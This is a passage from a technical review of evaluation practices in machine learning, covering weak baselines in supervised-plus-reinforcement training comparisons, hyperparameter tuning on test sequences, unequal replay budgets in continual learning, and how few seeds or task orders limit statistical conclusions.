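Limozin and colleagues re-ran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, each with a single seed, and both scored below their published results. LUFFY fell short by 3.8 points, as much as the headline lead over SRFT. The re-implementation may have missed something, or the new test setup may lower every model's score. If the setup lowers scores, the two-stage recipe's lead over the published SRFT score is an underestimate. If the re-implementation is flawed, the re-run scores understate LUFFY's performance, but the lead over SRFT doesn't depend on them.

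SRFT also leads by 2.6 points on the science and knowledge tests. Most of that comes from GPQA, where it scored 46.4 and the two-stage model scored 40.6. The supervised stage seems to be the weak point. After it, the two-stage model scored only 24.6 on GPQA, about what guessing among four options would give, and reinforcement learning then recovered 16 points. SRFT's published results are still the best in the table for abilities outside the training data.

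Compute also complicates the comparison. Limozin and colleagues estimate that the two-stage recipe with 50 reinforcement steps takes 3.6 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, compared with 6.7 × 10^19 for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10^19 for ReLIFT. By the same formula, the 500-step version would take about 14 × 10^19, roughly twice as many as LUFFY. The 50-step version's score of 55.6 is therefore fairer to compare with these two methods than the 500-step version's 57.0, and it is still higher than every mixed method's score on math.

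The two-stage recipe's lead looks much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model with much less math in its pretraining. The recipe averages 43.7 on five math tests, while HPT, the best mixed method, averages 21.5. But part of this gap may come from the prompt. The scores for HPT, SRFT and Prefix-RFT come from their own papers, which used a simplified prompt because Llama reportedly couldn't follow the full one. Limozin and colleagues found that it followed the full prompt without trouble after proper supervised training. Their re-runs of LUFFY and ReLIFT scored 14.4 and 15.6, so the gap is probably large whatever the prompt.

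Limozin and colleagues' experiments remove most of the published evidence that mixing the two kinds of training beats the older two-stage recipe on math. The experiments cover only math training on two models, and they don't show that mixing is useless. A mixed method that starts from a properly fine-tuned model might improve on the two-stage recipe, but none of the papers the group discusses reports trying this.

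Two-stage training may also be able to score higher than 57.0, because the authors took their supervised settings from the LUFFY and ReLIFT papers. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model with a higher score than another after supervised training can have a lower score after reinforcement learning. Worked solutions may contain correct steps that the model would rarely take by itself, and training equally hard on every step can be counterproductive. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2026), which covers hundreds of trained models with up to 12 billion parameters, also reports that high supervised scores can be misleading. Two other measurements predicted the final result much better: the loss on examples outside the training set, and how often at least one of many attempts at a problem succeeds. Someone tuning a two-stage baseline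 should therefore choose the first stage's settings by the score after the second stage, or by one of these predictors.

### Starting models that scored too low

A baseline can also look weak because of how researchers test it. Many papers on reinforcement learning report a gain, the score after training minus the score before, so the starting model is the baseline. Suppose that model solves 65 problems out of 100 but writes 15 of the correct answers in a form that the automatic checker can't read, so it scores 50. After training, it solves 66 and always uses the right form. The paper reports a gain of 16 points, although the model solves only one more problem.

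In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for language models with scores published by the developers of the Qwen models, or with a standardized evaluation by another group. In most of the papers, the starting score was far too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the starting model's properly measured score. The likely causes were prompts in the wrong format, poor extraction of answers, an unsuitable sampling temperature (which controls how random the answers are), or a tight limit on the length of answers. All of these problems can be fixed without training. Showing the model a few solved examples in the prompt can also help it use the expected format.

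One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, had attracted attention because meaningless rewards seemed to work. Its authors trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reported these gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems:

| Reward given for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 |
| Matching incorrect labels | 24.6 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 |
| Answers in the right format | 16.4 |

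If the starting score was too low, every gain in the table is too large by the same amount. The differences between rows are not affected, because all the runs began from the same model. The 7.4-point advantage of correct rewards over random ones is therefore safer to quote than the gains themselves. The 16.4-point gain from rewarding format alone also fits the suspicion that much of the training taught the model how to present its answers.

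Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and didn't run the models themselves. A better test setup might raise the trained model's score too, in which case some of the gain would remain. Chandak and colleagues concede that some of their reference scores came from prompts with solved examples, while some of the trained models had none. Their analysis shows that the reported gains are unreliable, but not how large the true gains are. Measuring those would mean testing both models with the same prompts and answer checker, which requires the trained weights. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release these weights and the individual answers behind each score.

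### Tuning on the sequence used for the test

Besides weak baselines, a comparison can be unfair because the new method's score is too high. This can happen when researchers choose the method's settings using the same results they report. In continual learning, researchers usually train through the whole sequence of tasks once for each candidate setting, pick the setting with the best results, and report its score on the same sequence. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, object that nobody could do this in practice, because the later tasks don't exist yet when training starts. They add that in many papers the settings are tuned directly on the test set rather than on separate data. Their examples include the papers that introduced DER, FOSTER and EASE, three methods discussed below.

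Some of the advantage from trying more settings is luck. If ten settings are equally good, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten single runs averages about 1.5 points above the true score. This gap grows with the number of settings tried, and a method with several adjustable parts has more settings to try than plain fine-tuning does.

Cha and Cho's remedy is to choose the settings on one sequence and test them on another. The two sequences have the same number of tasks and classes but contain different classes of images. For each method the authors:

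1. draw 30 random combinations of settings, covering general ones such as the learning rate as well as the method's own;
2. train with each combination on five random orders of the first set of classes;
3. keep the combination with the best balance between final accuracy and accuracy averaged over all the stages;
4. train with it on five orders of the second set of classes, and report that score.

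In about 8,000 experiments, they applied this to methods that start from random weights and methods that start from a pretrained model. The table below shows one case from the first group, with 100 classes learned in ten stages. All the methods had the same memory of 2,000 old images. "Default" means the settings in a public software library the authors used. DER here adds a new network for each task and is unrelated to DER++, the replay method mentioned earlier.

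| Method (year) | Final accuracy, default settings | Final accuracy, tuned | Final accuracy, new classes | Average over stages, tuned | Average over stages, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiC (2019) | 39.6 | 54.2 | 58.8 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| WA (2020) | 53.3 | 54.7 | 59.9 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| PODNet (2020) | 46.7 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| DER (2021) | 62.0 | 63.3 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| FOSTER (2022) | 60.7 | 58.4 | 61.5 | 72.0 | 68.4 |
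| MEMO (2022) | 59.6 | 57.9 | 61.9 | 71.3 | 71.4 |

Cha and Cho emphasize that FOSTER and MEMO fall behind the older WA, BiC and PODNet on the new classes. This is true of accuracy averaged over the stages, but FOSTER and MEMO are still ahead in final accuracy, by only a few points. A third recent method, BEEF, is missing from the table because its training repeatedly failed and produced no usable score.

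The older methods gained far more from tuning than the newer ones. With default settings, FOSTER leads BiC by 21.1 points in final accuracy. When both are tuned with the same search, the lead falls to 4.1 points, and to 2.7 on the new classes. Most of the lead therefore disappears before the classes change, and that part came from running BiC with poor settings, much as SRFT's margin came from a low learning rate.

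The results are weaker evidence for Cha and Cho's broader claim that the newest methods are overfitted to the sequences on which their authors tuned them. DER also beat FOSTER and MEMO on the first set of classes, with both default and tuned settings, so a change of classes can't explain why they trail it. The search may also have been too small for complicated methods. Cha and Cho list 13 adjustable settings for FOSTER and seven for simple replay, but they tried 30 random combinations for each. By their own selection measure, the combinations they found for FOSTER and MEMO are about half a point worse than the library's defaults. That difference is within the variation between runs, but it suggests that 30 combinations were too few to tune these two methods well.

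A clearer case is EASE, the most recent of the methods that start from a pretrained model. Cha and Cho tested it on one half of ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. It scored 78.3 when they had tuned it on the other half, but 63.4 when they had tuned it on photographs of birds. RanPAC, an older method, scored 80.7 and 80.4 under the same two conditions. Unlike RanPAC here, EASE evidently needs tuning data that resembles the data it is later used on. The conventional procedure can't reveal this difference, because its tuning and test data always come from the same source. But RanPAC isn't dependable everywhere. In one experiment on another dataset, its accuracy averaged 38.5 with a standard deviation of 31.1, so it must have failed badly on some of the class orders.

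### How much does the tuning procedure matter?

*Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (Lee, Hellan et al., 2024) reports a more reassuring result. It tested several ways of choosing settings for five replay methods, including the usual search over the whole sequence and a search on the first task alone. Searching on the first task is realistic, because its data is available when training starts, and takes much less computation. DER++ had 90 combinations to try, so for a sequence of ten tasks, the full search would require training on a task about 900 times, compared with about 100 for the first-task search.

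On average, the low-compute search lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points when the model had to choose among all the classes, and by 0.8 when it was given each image's task. Different combinations of settings produced widely different scores, and default settings usually did worse than tuned ones. But settings that worked well on the first task mostly worked well on the whole sequence.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the first task came from the same dataset as the rest, and Cha and Cho found the largest drop for EASE when the tuning data was of a different kind. Only one method, iCaRL, appears in both papers. Small average differences can still change a ranking. On Tiny ImageNet, with the model choosing among all the classes, DER++ scored 39.9 after the full search and 36.0 after the search on the first task. That difference, which is larger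 than the ones many papers use to claim progress, moved DER++ from second to fourth among the five methods.

### Settings that change with the task order

N-LoRA is an example of how detailed the tuning can get. Like O-LoRA, it trains a new set of added weights for each task, but it also applies a penalty that pushes most of them towards zero, so that different tasks rarely change the same weights. Yang, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Is Parameter Collision Hindering Continual Learning in LLMs?*, report that N-LoRA scores 78.8 on the four-task benchmark and 72.4 on the 15-task one, which is 3.0 and 2.8 points above O-LoRA. These are the settings they used for T5-large:

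| Task order | Learning rate | Strength of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (four tasks) | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| 4 (15 tasks) | 0.0005 | 0.4 or 1.2, depending on the task |
| 5 (the same 15 tasks) | 0.0008 | 0.55 |
| 6 (the same 15 tasks) | 0.001 | 1.8 |

Orders 4, 5 and 6 contain the same tasks, so the only reason to change the settings between them is the order of the tasks. Yang and colleagues don't describe how they chose the settings. The obvious way would be to train through each order several times and keep the settings that worked best.

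Their settings for a larger model, LLaMA-7B, are even harder to justify. Orders 1 and 2 both begin with DBpedia and then Amazon, and differ only in the order of the last two tasks. But the learning rate for DBpedia is 0.001 in one order and 0.0001 in the other, and the model makes ten passes over Amazon in one and five in the other. The last two tasks have not yet arrived when the model is trained on the first two, so only somebody who knew their order in advance could have a reason to change these settings.

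Yang and colleagues retrained the T5-large models five times with these settings and got averages of 78.5 and 72.3, almost the same as before, so lucky runs don't explain N-LoRA's scores. But new seeds don't test whether the settings would suit an order that they hadn't tried. They also trained N-LoRA for ten passes over the data, while Wang and colleagues had trained O-LoRA for one. Yang and colleagues describe their O-LoRA scores as their own results, but both averages are identical to the published ones. Most of their other baselines are copied from the O-LoRA paper. A better comparison would run N-LoRA with a single setting on all three long orders and give O-LoRA the same number of passes and the same search. This would show how much of the three-point lead is due to the method.

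### Choosing which layers to train

How much of the network to train is one choice that affects a comparison, though few authors think of it as a setting to tune. Researchers may update every layer, or freeze the early ones and train only those near the output. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, varied this choice and held everything else fixed. They used ResNet-18, an image network made of eight blocks, and trained the last one, two, three or six blocks, or all eight. They compared five continual-learning methods on five image datasets, with 11 task orders for each.

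The ranking of the five methods changed with the number of trained blocks. Iordache and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of methods and −1 when they disagree on every pair. The average τ ranged from 0.49 on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, to 0.79 on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. On average, changing the number of trained blocks therefore reversed between two and three of the ten pairs of methods on Fashion MNIST and about one on KMNIST. Rankings differed most between training very few blocks and training all of them.

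The likely reason is that freezing a layer limits both learning and forgetting. With more blocks to train, the weights changed more and the models forgot more. A method that works by restraining changes to the weights has less effect when most of the network is frozen, so its advantage over other methods can shrink or disappear.

Several features of the study make the reversals hard to interpret. Iordache and colleagues kept the same learning rate and method settings at every depth, and they acknowledge that this may explain some of the reversals. A penalty strength that suits a network trained in full may be far too strong or too weak when only one block can change. Some methods also had similar average scores, so some pairs would probably swap ranks between two repeats at the same depth. The network began with random weights, so the frozen blocks were untrained, whereas people who freeze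 layers in practice nearly always start from a pretrained model. It is also unclear which method the paper means by DER. It introduces DER as the method that expands the network, but later explains its results by the replay of stored outputs, which is how a different method with the same abbreviation works.

The study does show that a ranking obtained by training the whole network may not hold when you train only part of it. This matters for language models because some papers train all the weights and others train only a small added set, as with LoRA. In Du and colleagues' results on the 15 tasks, for instance, O-LoRA far outperformed sequential fine-tuning with one shared set of LoRA weights, but barely outperformed sequential fine-tuning of all the weights.

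## Do the methods get the same amount of old data to replay?

Even when every method is well tuned, one may score higher only because it can replay more old data. The developers of DER++ released figures in 2020 that show how large this effect can be. They split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into tasks and trained for a single pass over the data. Plain replay stores old images with their labels. DER++ also stores the outputs the model gave for each image and trains the model to keep giving them. FDR, a similar method, saves these outputs only at the end of each task.

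| Stored images | Plain replay | DER++ | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 37.64 | 41.93 | 21.22 |
| 500 | 45.22 | 48.04 | 21.06 |
| 5,120 | 50.28 | 53.31 | 20.57 |

With 200 stored images, DER++ leads plain replay by 4.3 points. But plain replay gains 7.6 points when its store grows to 500, which puts it 3.3 points ahead of DER++ with 200. An author who gave plain replay 500 images and copied the DER++ score for 200 could present plain replay as the better method. A larger store doesn't help every method. FDR makes poor use of old data and scores about 21 with every store size.

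The developers warned that after a single pass over the data, it is hard to tell whether a low score comes from forgetting or from too little training. Joint training scored 56.7 after one pass and 92.2 after many. The benefit of an extra 300 images could be different in a longer run.

### Units that don't convert

Papers state replay budgets as a number of stored examples (in total or per class), as megabytes, as a percentage of the old data, or as a ratio of old to new examples. Converting one unit into another requires details that papers often leave out. A store of 2,000 images, for example, amounts to the following on three common datasets:

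| | Images per class | Share of training set | Uncompressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 4% | 6.1 MB |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 4% | 6.1 MB |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 2% | 24.6 MB |

A fixed total also has to cover more classes as training goes on. If a researcher splits CIFAR-100 into ten tasks, a store of 2,000 images holds 200 per class after the first task and 20 after the last. Other researchers fix the number of images per class and let the store grow. In one of the ten experimental set-ups from the literature that Prabhu, Torr and Dokania list in *GDumb* (2020), the store grows from 1,000 to 2,000 images as new classes arrive. Two papers can therefore both report a store of 2,000 images, although one method had twice as many old images as the other early in training.

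A replay ratio specifies how often the model trains on old examples, but not how many different ones it has. A percentage can refer to the data from each past task, all the old data together, or the current stage's dataset. The amount of old data differs little between these readings when there is one past task, but can differ sevenfold when there are seven.

### Stored models, extra passes and task labels

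Some methods store no old images, so counting stored images would give them a budget of zero even though they use memory for other things. LwF keeps a copy of the earlier model and uses its outputs as a guide. In a CIFAR-10 comparison that Prabhu and colleagues report, this took 4.38 MB, more than the 3.07 MB needed to store 1,000 images. A network that generates imitations of old images took 34.5 MB and led to an accuracy of 15.3%, compared with 41.3% for plain replay with the 1,000 images.

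A method can also get more out of the same store by training on it more often. Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, gave plain replay 8,000 stored images from CIFAR-100. It scored 34.9 when each training step included ten of them and 43.0 when each step included 118. By a rough count, the model trained on each stored image about 18 times in the first case and about 210 times in the second. With the larger batches, plain replay matched SCR, a more elaborate method. SCR had seemed far better with this store when it used the larger batches and plain replay used the smaller ones.

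Telling a method which task each test image belongs to can raise its score more than any amount of stored data. On Split MNIST, elastic weight consolidation, which keeps no images, scored 19.8 without this information and 98.6 with it, a gain of 79 points. GDumb, which stores 4,400 images, gained two points, from 97.8 to 99.8.

### Training on the store alone

GDumb is a deliberately crude method. As data arrives, it stores examples until the store is full. After that, it makes room for new classes by deleting random examples from whichever class has the most. When someone needs predictions, it trains a new network from scratch on the stored examples and nothing else. This isn't sequential training at all, because no stage starts from earlier weights. GDumb still beat many methods designed for continual learning, including ER-MIR, which replays the stored examples that the next update would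 harm most. These are final accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Stored images | Plain replay | ER-MIR | GDumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 27.5 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| 500 | 33.1 | 40.0 | 45.8 |
| 1,000 | 41.3 | 47.6 | 61.3 |

The other two methods trained on all the data as it arrived, as well as on the store, but did worse than a network trained on only 1,000 images. Their scores are therefore no evidence that they kept anything useful from the data they didn't store. This makes training on the store alone a good baseline for any replay method, and it takes little compute when the store is small.

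The comparison was unequal in other ways too. GDumb could make many passes over its store, while its rivals in this set-up could use each new image only once. GDumb also used an augmentation that pastes patches of one image into another. The plain-replay scores look low as well. With 200 and 500 images, the DER++ developers got 37.6 and 45.2 from plain replay, again in one pass, which is 10 and 12 points higher than in the table above. Against those scores, GDumb loses with 200 images and leads by only 0.6 points with 500, and DER++ beats GDumb both times. The two set-ups may differ in their networks or their handling of images, but much of GDumb's lead seems to depend on how well plain replay was implemented.

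GDumb also did worse than other methods in some of its own paper's comparisons. When methods could make repeated passes over each of 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, with 2,000 stored images, GDumb scored 24.1, while iCaRL scored 42.9 and BiC 46.9. Those two methods evidently retained a lot that the stored images alone couldn't provide. In another set-up, with task labels and 1,105 stored images, plain replay scored 68.5 and GDumb 60.3.

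The later experiments by Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues also favor plain replay over GDumb. They tuned every method with 200 trials and let each store 2,000 CIFAR-100 images. Plain replay scored 28.2 and GDumb 18.5. Seven of the eight continual-learning methods scored between 28.2 and 30.4, so the more elaborate ones gained at most about two points over plain replay. With a much larger store, GDumb could overtake the sequentially trained methods unless they used larger replay batches. GDumb's success therefore gave good reason to doubt particular benchmarks and baselines, but it didn't show that sequential training is useless.

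### Counting every megabyte

Li and colleagues added up all the memory a method needs beyond the network itself, including stored images, internal representations of images, copies of old models, added modules and learned prompts. They then compared methods at several memory budgets on four image datasets.

Among networks trained from scratch, newer methods did not always score higher than older ones at equal memory. At about 100 MB on CIFAR-10, iCaRL, a replay method from 2017, scored 91.4 and WA, from 2020, scored 82.3. At 4 MB, iCaRL scored only about 35. The entire training set takes 154 MB uncompressed, so 100 MB used only for images could hold about two thirds of it. With room for that much old data, a score of 91.4 is weak evidence that iCaRL resists forgetting.

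Methods built on pretrained networks gained much less from extra memory. On Tiny ImageNet, RanPAC's accuracy rose from 88.3 to 89.6 as its memory grew from 16 to 439 MB. L2P, which learns prompts for a frozen network, used over 440 MB but scored below CodaPrompt, a similar method that used less than 4% as much memory.

Li and colleagues left the network out of the memory budget because different approaches use networks of different sizes. This is fair among methods that share a network, and the pretrained methods were plotted separately. Comparing across the two groups would ignore what a pretrained network learned from a large collection of images before the first task. Some methods can't adjust their memory and appear at only one budget. A limit in megabytes also doesn't limit how often a method trains on its stored data.

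### When unequal budgets make sense

Sometimes replay isn't allowed. In Farquhar and Gal's hospital example, the first hospital's records can't leave the building, so a method's score when it replays 2,000 of them is irrelevant. Li and colleagues note that privacy concerns and data regulations often rule out keeping raw user data, and that robots and small devices may have to process data immediately without storing it. In these settings, a method that stores no data and scores 60 is more useful than a replay method that scores 70.

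Printing both scores, with each method's budget beside them, is still useful because the ten-point difference shows how much the restriction lowers the score. The reason for the restriction also matters. A hospital might accept a copy of the old model because it contains no patient records as such, but the copy could be too large for a small device.

### Changing the ratio

The same issues arise with text. In *SuRe*, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) argue that papers on language models have underrated replay, partly because the competing methods are told where one task ends and the replay methods are not. Their own method stores the most surprising examples, meaning those to which the model gives the lowest probability. They also tried adding "slow" weights, a running average of the weights during training, and using them to test the model.

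They trained T5 on the 15 text tasks from the O-LoRA paper, with a store of 300 examples, and varied the ratio of old to new examples. In the table, "online" methods fill their store without information about the task boundaries. The other methods store the same number of examples from each task, either before or after training on it. All scores are averages over three task orders with three runs each.

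| Old to new | Random, online | Random, after | Surprise, before | Surprise, after | Slow random, after | Slow surprise, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 70.96 | 73.35 | 73.63 | 74.22 | 74.79 | 76.12 |
| 1:4 | 70.60 | 72.26 | 73.23 | 73.00 | 73.76 | 75.01 |
| 1:8 | 70.33 | 69.10 | 70.11 | 70.70 | 71.00 | 72.69 |
| 1:16 | 66.25 | 66.62 | 68.38 | 68.36 | 68.34 | 69.42 |

Online random replay falls from 70.96 to 66.25, with most of the drop between 1:8 and 1:16. The best method at 1:16 scores lower than online random replay at 1:8, so an author could reverse their ranking just by giving online random replay twice as much old data.

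The ranking also changes when all methods share the same ratio. Slow surprise stays first, but online random replay moves from last place at 1:2 and 1:4 to fourth at 1:8, ahead of one of the surprise methods. Hazard and colleagues write that the surprise methods consistently beat the random ones, which isn't true at 1:8. They also write that slow surprise leads slow random by 2.48 points at the lowest ratio, but their table gives 1.08. The 75.01 at 1:4 may be a copying error, because another of their tables gives 74.56 for 300 stored examples and 75.01 for 500. Slow surprise would be first with either score.

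Much of the apparent advantage of storing surprising examples comes from knowing the task boundaries. At 1:2, storing surprising examples after each task beats online random replay by 3.26 points. Storing random examples after each task beats it by 2.39 points, so choosing surprising ones adds 0.87.

The store's size mattered much less than the replay ratio. At a ratio of 1:4, online random replay scored 69.8 with 150 stored examples and 70.7 with 1,500. One likely reason is that each task had only 1,000 training examples, so the method replayed only about 250 old ones per task, too few to make much use of a large store. A paper on these tasks that reported only the store's size would omit the ratio, the more important part of the replay budget.

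Hazard and colleagues' replay ratio is ambiguous. They define 1:2 as one old example for every two new ones. Their algorithm adds 32 old examples to a batch of 64 new ones, but according to their implementation notes, replay happens only at every other training step. That would be 32 old examples for every 128 new ones, or 1:4.

### What counts as old data for a language model?

The old data in these experiments comes from earlier benchmark tasks. For a language model, the data from pretraining and post-training is old data too, and outsiders often can't see it. Replaying data from a benchmark task helps the model retain that task, but may do little to preserve what the model learned before the benchmark began.

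Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks in turn, with 5,000 examples per task. They regard keeping the models' instruction-following ability as the practical goal, but they measure only final accuracy and backward transfer on the eight tasks. In their method, On-Policy Replay, the model answers old prompts again after each stage and the best answers are stored for replay, whereas ordinary replay keeps the original answers.

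Both methods have a replay budget of "1%" in the main comparison, but the paper defines it differently for each. Ordinary replay mixes in 1% of every past task, which is 50 examples per task and 350 by the last stage. On-Policy Replay takes 1% of the current task's size and divides it among the past tasks, for a total of 50 examples. Taken literally, these definitions give ordinary replay seven times as many old examples by the last stage. However, On-Policy Replay chooses its 50 from answers to all 5,000 prompts of every past task, except those that are too long. By the last stage, it has to keep up to 35,000 old prompts and generate an answer to each, so it needs access to much more old data than ordinary replay even though it trains on less. It wouldn't help someone who had to delete users' prompts.

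Equal numbers of examples can also contain very different amounts of text. The average example has 39 tokens in one of the math tasks and 3,550 in the meeting summarization task, so fifty examples come to about 2,000 and 178,000 tokens respectively, before the limit of 2,048 tokens per example removes or shortens some of them.

The replay budget also affects which method scores higher. For Qwen2.5-7B, On-Policy Replay has an average final accuracy of 65.45 with a 1% budget, compared with 62.57 for ordinary replay. With a 10% budget, ordinary replay is slightly ahead, at 66.08 to 65.92. On-Policy Replay still has better backward transfer at 10% (−0.65 against −1.37), so by the identity that links these measures, its average score just after learning each task must have been about 0.8 points lower than ordinary replay's.

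Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, avoided the problem of unknown pretraining data by training over 100 models from scratch, which they also released. They pretrained one model with a billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of educational web text, then trained it on 50 billion more tokens, mostly mathematical. They tried four amounts of replay within those 50 billion. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, the models had these scores on a test of school math problems:

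| Replayed web text (tokens) | Math text (tokens) | Replay as share of pretraining data | Replay as share of later mix | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 billion | 0% | 0% | 19.27 |
| 1.6 billion | 48.4 billion | 1% | 3.2% | 16.21 |
| 8 billion | 42 billion | 5% | 16% | 21.01 |
| 16 billion | 34 billion | 10% | 32% | 15.22 |

Qi and colleagues recommend a replay budget of around 5%, which matches the best run only if it means 5% of the pretraining data. A reader who instead made old text 5% of the later training mix would replay 2.5 billion tokens, much closer to the amount in the run that did worse than no replay.

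The scores go down, up and down again, which is hard to explain by the amount of replay. Less math text might account for the drop in the last row, but in a separate experiment with a fixed 8 billion tokens of replay, Qi and colleagues found that math scores leveled off after about 32 billion tokens of math text. Differences between training runs could explain the pattern. The test also measures the new skill, while replay is meant to protect old ones. There is better evidence that replay protects old skills. On general language tasks, the model with 8 billion tokens of replay scored higher than the model with none at every length of math training they tried.

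Training stages can overlap even when no example appears twice. Qi and colleagues drew their reinforcement-learning problems from the same sources as their fine-tuning problems, and made sure that the two sets shared no examples. If we count only repeated examples, the replay budget is zero. But the model is still trained on the same kind of problem, so a good math score after reinforcement learning wouldn't show that the model can keep the skill without further training on it.

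### Lasting without rehearsal, or because of it

In Chen, Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B's ability to classify statements about monetary policy clearly depended on replay. Without replay, it scored 73.7 just after learning the task and 28.4 at the end of sequential fine-tuning. With ordinary replay at 1%, it scored 73.5 and 69.9. The score without replay had dropped to zero after the fifth task and returned to 65.8 after the sixth, so the model probably still had the knowledge but sometimes answered in the wrong form. A few old examples may have been enough to keep its answers in the right form.

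The same distinction applies to safety. Neither study tested safety, so this example is invented. A model refuses 95% of harmful requests after safety training. One team then trains it on programming problems alone, and it still refuses 94%. Another team mixes safety examples into the programming data and also measures 94%. Both teams could report that safety was preserved, with one point of forgetting. But only the first team has evidence that refusal can survive programming training without safety examples. If a customer later fine-tunes the second team's model on programming data alone, its refusal rate could drop sharply.

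Mixing in safety examples may well be the better way to build a model, since users care how it behaves. But the claim has to say that the model kept refusing while its developers kept training it on examples of refusal. To find out whether the refusals would last without those examples, the second team could continue training on programming alone and test again at intervals.

The second team's 94% also leaves open whether the model remembered its original safety training or learned to refuse again from the mixed-in examples. To help tell which, the team could run a control similar to GDumb, training a version of the model from before the safety training on the same mixture of programming and safety data. If that version also reached 94%, the mixed-in examples would be enough to explain the result, and the score would not be evidence that any of the original safety training had lasted.

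## How much can one seed or a few task orders show?

Chance differences between training runs may explain the uneven math scores in Qi and colleagues' replay experiment. They may also explain any small gap between two methods, even when researchers tuned both well and gave them equal replay.

Scores vary between repeated experiments for at least four reasons: the training seed, the task order, the hardware, and the test, which has a limited number of questions and often some randomness in the answers. Hardware matters because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different sequence, which changes the rounding. Measuring the effect of each source of variation requires repeated runs in which that source varies. Testing one model 20 times doesn't show how much retraining would change its score, and training with 20 seeds on one task order doesn't show how much a different order would change it.

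### Three orders or three runs?

Wang and colleagues report results "averaged over 3 runs" in a table with three task orders for each benchmark. This could mean one training run on each order or three runs on every order. *Learning Attentional Mixture of LoRAs for Language Model Continual Learning* (2024) also has three orders and refers to "the three runs", which suggests one run per order. If so, the differences between the runs mix the effects of order and seed, and a reader can't estimate either. Liang and Li avoided the problem by repeating each experiment three times with different seeds.

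Three orders are also a small fraction of those possible. Four tasks can be arranged in 24 orders, and 15 tasks in more than a trillion. *Bilinear Optimization Divergence* (2026) still tests Qwen3-8B on three orders of the same four tasks.

### The arithmetic of few runs

One run gives no estimate of how much a score varies. With several runs, the usual 95% interval for the true average is

mean ± t × s / √n

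where n is the number of runs and s is their standard deviation. The multiplier t is larger for small n, because a few runs give only a rough idea of the spread. It is 4.30 for three runs and 2.78 for five. The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that their scores roughly follow a normal distribution.

The last column below shows the smallest difference between two methods' averages that is significant at the 5% level, if each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

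| Runs per method | 95% interval | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | mean ± 9.0 s | 6.5 points |
| 3 | mean ± 2.5 s | 3.4 points |
| 5 | mean ± 1.24 s | 2.2 points |
| 10 | mean ± 0.72 s | 1.4 points |

A smaller gap may still be real. If one method were truly 3.4 points better, three runs of each would give a significant result only about half the time. After three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

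The copied baseline of 28.5 for sequential fine-tuning is an average over three task orders, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 58. The whole interval is below O-LoRA's 75.8, so the number of orders isn't the main problem with that comparison. But quoting 28.5 as the typical score over all orders implies far more precision than three orders can give.

It is better to choose the number of runs before seeing the results. In *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, Bell and Lawrence (2022) ran a pilot experiment and calculated that they needed 21 sets of artificial tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the effect they expected. They then discarded the pilot data and generated new tasks.

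### What pairing gains

Some task orders are hard for every method. If two methods go through the same orders, a researcher can compare them within each order, so that much of this shared difficulty cancels out. The variance of the difference between methods A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

so pairing helps when the two scores rise and fall together. The same applies to runs paired by seed.

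In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained T5-base on ten biomedical text datasets in eight random orders. The table shows average final accuracy for four of the methods they tested. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) and L2 penalize changes to the weights, while LAMOL generates imitation examples of old tasks and replays them.

| Order | EWC | LAMOL | L2 | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
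| 1 | 51.2 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 58.1 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| 3 | 41.3 | 47.7 | 61.0 | 62.6 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 50.9 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
| 5 | 48.1 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 58.1 |
| 6 | 45.4 | 54.3 | 57.3 | 58.8 |
| 7 | 43.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 58.9 |
| 8 | 56.2 | 54.2 | 69.9 | 60.9 |

LAMOL beats EWC by 3.9 points on average. This gap is significant in a paired test, where the threshold is 3.1 points, but not in an unpaired test, where it is about 4.1. The paired test compares the two methods within each task order, and LAMOL was ahead in seven of the eight.

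Replay beats L2 by an average of 1.25 points over all eight orders, but L2 leads by 9.0 points in order 8 and trails by 7.8 in order 4. L2 has the higher average in 19 of the 56 possible sets of three orders, so a comparison that used only three could easily have produced the opposite ranking.

Zeng and colleagues used a paired test that doesn't assume a normal distribution. If two methods are equally good, each difference between them is as likely to be positive as negative. The test tries every combination of signs and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. For LAMOL and EWC, 6 of the 256 combinations do, a probability of 2.3%. With three orders, there are eight combinations, so the probability can't fall below 25% even if one method wins every time. Getting below 5% takes at least six orders.

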